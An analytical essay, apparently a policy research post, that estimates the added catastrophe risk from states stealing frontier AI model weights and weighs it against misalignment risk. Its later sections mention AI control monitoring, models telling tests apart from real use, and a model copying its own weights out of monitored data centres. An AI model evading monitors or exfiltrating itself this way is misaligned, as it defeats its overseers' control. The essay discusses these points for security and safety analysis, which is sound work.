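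Deterring theft requires tracing it to the thief. Gekker and colleagues think the US government usually manages this for major cyberattacks but finds it harder to prove its case in public. Suppose, with invented figures, that a stolen model is worth $10 billion to a state and that the state expects the victim to discover and trace one theft in four. The punishment would then have to cost the state more than $40 billion for it to expect a net loss from the theft. Sanctions on that scale against a large economy would also hurt the country imposing them, and the thief might retaliate.

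Two further objections concern the threat itself. A government that publicly calls AI models strategic assets may convince other states that the models are worth stealing. States also spy on each other constantly, usually without severe punishment, so a rival may doubt that stealing weights would be punished more severely. A clear policy might still discourage an undecided state, which is all that Gekker and colleagues hope for.

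*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a harsher kind of deterrence, in which any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centres. A state that used stolen weights for such a bid would face the same threat. But rivals can only sabotage a project they know about. They might notice a huge data centre running thousands of AI researchers, but they would be less likely to notice a state using its stolen copy for hacking, which it could run on seven servers in an ordinary building.

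Sabotage as a deterrent also conflicts with SL5. Thiergart argues that developers would need SL5 even if China caught up, because each side would then have strong reasons to sabotage the other's research. The better a country protects its data centres, the less its rivals can rely on sabotage to hold it back. Those rivals might act before the protection was complete, or try harder to steal the weights while they still could.

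## Weighing the objection in the comparison with misalignment

Even if every leading developer reached SL5, a determined state would still have a fair chance of stealing at least one of their models. How much this adds to the risk of a catastrophe depends mostly on what happens after the theft, which is what we know least about. Theft would also make misaligned models more dangerous, so not all of its harm should be counted under misuse when comparing the two risks.

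### A simple estimate

We can estimate the risk that theft adds by multiplying three probabilities:

Added risk = P(theft) × P(use) × P(catastrophe)

- P(theft) is the chance that a state takes the weights of at least one leading model within the period, here two years.
- P(use) is the chance that the thief can then run the model well enough for a dangerous purpose.
- P(catastrophe) is the chance that the thief's use of the model, or its spread to other people, then causes a catastrophe that would not have happened without the theft.

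For this estimate, a catastrophe means at least a million deaths or a lasting seizure of power. If a state would have launched the same attack with a downloaded model, the theft adds nothing to the estimate.

| Input | What there is evidence for | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| P(theft) | Two leading developers are reportedly at or just below SL3 | How often states will try, and how often they will succeed |
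| P(use) | A few dozen chips can run one copy, and one copy can hack well | Whether the thief's project needs one copy or thousands |
| P(catastrophe) | States have shown some restraint, hacking tools have leaked, and open-weight models are only months behind | The probability itself |

### The chance of losing at least one model

In the online exchange described earlier, the target for "state-proof" security was that a top-priority effort against one developer fails 80 to 90% of the time over two years. Suppose that four developers all reach this target, that a state makes a separate effort against each, and that the efforts are independent. The probability that all four fail is then between 0.8⁴ (41%) and 0.9⁴ (66%), so the chance that the state steals at least one developer's weights is about 34 to 59%.

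These figures describe an industry much better protected than today's. They also assume that a state tries to steal weights, though four top-priority operations would use up much of even the most capable state's capacity. If the chance of any state trying were only one in four, the chance of a theft would fall to between 9 and 15%.

| Developers and attempts | Each developer stops 90% of attempts | Each developer stops 80% of attempts |
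|---|---|---|
| One developer | 10% | 20% |
| Two, independent attempts | 19% | 36% |
| Four, independent attempts | 34% | 59% |
| Eight, independent attempts | 57% | 83% |
| Four, partly linked attempts | 22% | 40% |
| Four, fully linked attempts | 10% | 20% |

Attempts are linked when their success depends on the same thing, such as a hidden flaw in chips that all four developers use. In the fully linked case, the state gets either every model or none. In the partly linked case, there is a 50% chance that the attempts succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. Links make it less likely that a state gets at least one model, but much more likely that it gets all of them. Since the leading models have similar abilities, a thief gains most from the first one it steals.

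Developers could also learn from attacks on each other. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, suggests that other companies would tighten their security after a theft, so a thief might get only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if it got many. Tightening security after a theft is too late to prevent the first one, but a warning after a failed attempt could prevent it. If four attempts each have a 20% chance of success, the chance of losing at least one model is 59%. If a warning after a failed first attempt would cut the chance for each of the other three to 10%, the overall chance is 42%.

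Weaker protection has a much larger effect. If each of the four developers had only a 50% chance of stopping the state, the chance of at least one theft would be 94%. Even one weak developer raises the chance substantially. If three developers stopped 90% of attempts and one stopped half, it would be 64%, nearly double what it would be if all four stopped 90%. Protection probably does vary between developers. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind.

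Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, argued in a 2025 interview (80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*) that if ten companies have similar models and three of them somehow make theft impossible, a state will steal from one of the other seven. If each company has an even chance of stopping a theft, perfect protection at three of them lowers the chance of losing a model only from 99.9% to 99.2%. Karnofsky thinks protection against sabotage is different, because three models that people can still trust are very useful if attackers have tampered with the other seven.

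His argument is weaker when one company is clearly ahead. Protecting that company's model then provides most of the benefit, because a thief would get a less capable model from anyone else. The argument is also weaker over the six months or so that a model stays ahead. In that time, four developers who each meet the two-year target together have a 10 to 20% chance of losing a model to theft, although they soon have new models to protect.

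### A low case and a high case

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| P(theft) | 34% | 59% |
| P(use) | 50% | 95% |
| P(catastrophe) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Added risk over two years | 0.017%, or about 1 in 5,800 | 5.6%, or about 1 in 18 |

The high figure for use fits a major state that wants a hacking tool, while the low figure fits a thief whose project needs a great deal of computing power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which developers hold training spending steady but use a hundred times more computing power to run their models. A thief would then avoid only the training cost and still have to pay the much larger cost of running the model at the scale leading models run today. That expense would matter much more for automated AI research than for hacking.

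The two figures for catastrophe are guesses that differ by a factor of 100, while the figures for theft and use each differ by less than a factor of two. So the result depends mainly on the guess about catastrophe after a theft.

Suppose keeping misuse low requires an added risk below 1% over two years. In the low case, the added risk is at most 0.1%, even if a state is certain to steal a model and able to run it. In the high case, the developers could get below 1% only by reducing the chance of a theft to about 10%. Each of the four would have to stop about 97% of top-priority efforts, which is more than SL5 would achieve even under its optimistic definition. The added risk exceeds 1% once the chance of catastrophe passes about 6% if the other two inputs are at their low values, or about 2% if both are at their high values.

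Leaks from a careful thief are unlikely to push the chance that high. Using the earlier invented figure of a 5% chance each year that a state loses control of its copy, a model that stays ahead of what anyone can download for six months has about a 2.5% chance of leaking in that time. Even if one such leak in ten led to a catastrophe, leaks would contribute only 0.25%. A total near 10% would have to come mainly from what the state does itself, such as seizing power or starting a war it expects to win, or from a thief that deliberately sells access. If the thief had a 50% chance of selling access, and one sale in ten led to a catastrophe, sales would contribute 5%.

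So the conclusion also depends on whether the tractability claim covers governments. If it covers only people outside government, the added risk is about 0.14% with a careful thief and 2.8% with one that may sell the model, using the high figures for theft and use. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post on security at AI companies, argues that partial security is valuable because the most capable intelligence services don't want terrorists to have the model either, so it helps to keep out everyone else. Stopping only poorer and more reckless states would do little about a major power's own plans, but it could remove much of the danger that a thief would pass the model on.

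### Unsolved problems and unpaid-for ones

There is no agreed figure for misalignment risk to compare with these estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers whose estimates of existential risk from AI had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0 to 70%. The question covered AI risk in general, so even a precise answer would not isolate misalignment. Language models gave an average of 10.2% and overwhelmingly named loss of control as the main cause, but they learned from human writing, so their agreement is weak evidence about the danger.

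The tractability claim is about how well people know how to reduce each risk, so a large risk can still be tractable. Some problems are unsolved, meaning that nobody knows a method that would work, or how to tell whether one has worked. For others, people know roughly what to do but haven't committed the money, time or political effort.

Jeffrey Ladish, who gave the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, thinks the work of protecting weights is unfunded. He expected SL5 to take perhaps five years and about a third of an AI company's budget, but thought that, unlike alignment, it required no new fundamental science. He called it one of the most tractable problems in AI safety.

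The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage agrees that the problem is solvable. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), he compares weights to the secret keys that let browsers check whether a website is genuine. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet companies routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them. Few people need direct access to either the keys or a model's weights. The comparison shows that something in constant use can stay secret, but it is weaker evidence that AI companies can achieve this soon, because using a key takes one simple calculation inside a small device, while running a large model takes dozens of powerful chips.

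SL5 security seems affordable. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres in the United States would cost tens of billions of dollars. By comparison, at the $30,000 per H100 assumed earlier, as much computing power as Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has would cost about $35 billion. Nevo also wants the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command to attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws and physical break-ins. If they got in, the developer would know what to fix. If they failed, that wouldn't prove the system secure, but it would be useful evidence because security measures work the same way in a test as in a real theft.

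A model may behave differently in a test than in real use, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to tell the two apart. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how one country could check another's models. They concluded that many of a model's important properties might remain impossible to verify even if inspectors could be sure of testing the right model securely. Google's safety framework recommends security levels for many dangerous capabilities but none for those related to misalignment, because its approach to misalignment is too new, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

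In a personal post of February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky compared misalignment with state theft of model weights. He thought researchers might come to understand misalignment very well, possibly with AI's help, but might also end up with only "an educated guess about the level of risk". RAND had listed what security against the best-resourced states would require, but he didn't think a fast-moving AI company could meet those requirements any time soon.

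This is the main argument on the other side. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years they would have models that needed protection against states. He saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's official announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company had expected that it would probably be "difficult or impossible" to stop states from misusing its models on its own.

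Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who co-founded it, and his argument excuses the company from an expensive promise. But both RAND and Gekker et al. also expected SL5 to take about five years.

Cooperation among rivals may be harder to get than money. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some AI companies don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would welcome a competitor's pause as a chance to win. A binding agreement could help all the developers if each wanted to slow down and improve its security and feared that the others wouldn't, but he said the AI race isn't like this. If he is right, governments would have to force the unwilling companies to improve their security, and American law wouldn't reach China's companies.

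Money and motive have not always been enough to prevent theft either. One of Ladish's own examples is China's theft of designs for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost the United States more than $50 billion. The attackers broke into less secure suppliers first. A commenter on *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a post about theft and safety research, thought security was probably much less tractable than technical safety work, though perhaps more important. One possible reason is that a company can make its own models safer without anyone's cooperation, while its security does less good if a state can steal a similar model elsewhere.

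The two sides partly mean different things by "tractable". If it means that people know roughly what to build, most of SL4 and much of SL5 qualify. A few parts of SL5 are still unsolved, such as how to run a widely used public model under it and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. If "tractable" means that protection will be ready when dangerous models are, security against states does not qualify, because designing chips and building secure sites takes years, and more money can shorten that only so much.

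The tractability claim depends on the second meaning, because a method that arrives three years after the model can't keep catastrophic misuse low in the meantime. Misalignment is no more tractable by this standard, since nobody knows when a reliable way to check a model's aims will exist. Security against states can therefore be better understood than misalignment and still not be tractable in the sense the claim requires.

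### What theft does to misalignment

A stolen model may be misaligned, and the thief may not take the precautions its developer took. Braun makes this argument about AI control, methods for getting useful work from a model even if it is trying to undermine the people running it. For example, the developer might use a second model to check the first one's actions, and limit what the first can do without permission. Like filters against misuse, these precautions don't come with the weights.

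Ladish adds that a government willing to steal a model is unlikely to be the most careful with it. A state under pressure to catch up might skip precautions and quickly train something more powerful. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* includes a version of this in its list of outcomes to avoid: a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, uses it to build a superintelligence, and loses control of it.

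The thief has reason to be careful too, because no government wants to lose control of its own AI. One of Braun's commenters expected thieves to steal the safety methods along with the model, and wanted developers to publish those methods and explain why they use them. Another commenter thought China and the United States might agree to slow down and guard their copies even after a theft. Both are possible, but a thief that wants to keep its copy secret can't easily ask the developer what went wrong in testing or let outside inspectors check its precautions.

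Theft can also reduce the time a developer is willing to spend on safety. Gekker and colleagues warn that it could wipe out years of technological advantage and intensify the race. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer needs eight months at full speed to turn its current model into a far more capable one. A rival with a stolen copy and a fifth of the computing power would need 40 months. But if the developer can't rule out that the rival is four times faster than it looks, it has to plan for ten months, which leaves two for safety. Without the theft, if the rival needed six months to match the current model, the developer would have eight months for safety.

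This pressure would exist even if the stolen model were perfectly aligned, because the developer might rush to build a misaligned successor. But the possibility of theft could also reduce the pressure to race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that if the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening. Securing the weights would then give both sides more reason to race. The post presents this only as a possibility, and nobody has tested either account. The loss of monitoring is a more certain effect of theft than any change in the speed of the race.

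All this makes it hard to conclude that theft turns misuse into the harder problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without theft the risk from misuse is 1% and the risk from misalignment is 5%, and that theft adds three percentage points to misuse. If theft added nothing to misalignment, the two risks would be almost equal, at 4% and 5%. If it added one point, they would be 4% and 6%. Theft makes misuse the larger risk only if it adds more to misuse than the original gap plus whatever it adds to misalignment. Some of the worst outcomes of theft also count as misalignment. If a state loses control of a system it built with a stolen model, the catastrophe comes from the system's own aims, even though the theft was deliberate.

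The two problems also share some solutions. Banerjee notes that the thief might be the model itself, copying its weights to computers that nobody is monitoring. A cap on outgoing data would hinder the model as well as a spy. Scher and Thiergart observe that one promising way to monitor every copy of a model is to keep the weights inside one closely watched data centre. If developers can't keep weights from leaving, they lose a defence against misalignment and can no longer assume that they control every copy.

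According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, however, strict security would slow safety research too, because much of the most promising work consists of experiments on the newest models. A developer that restricted access to its best model to keep a foreign state from stealing it would also make it harder for its own researchers to find out whether the model was safe.
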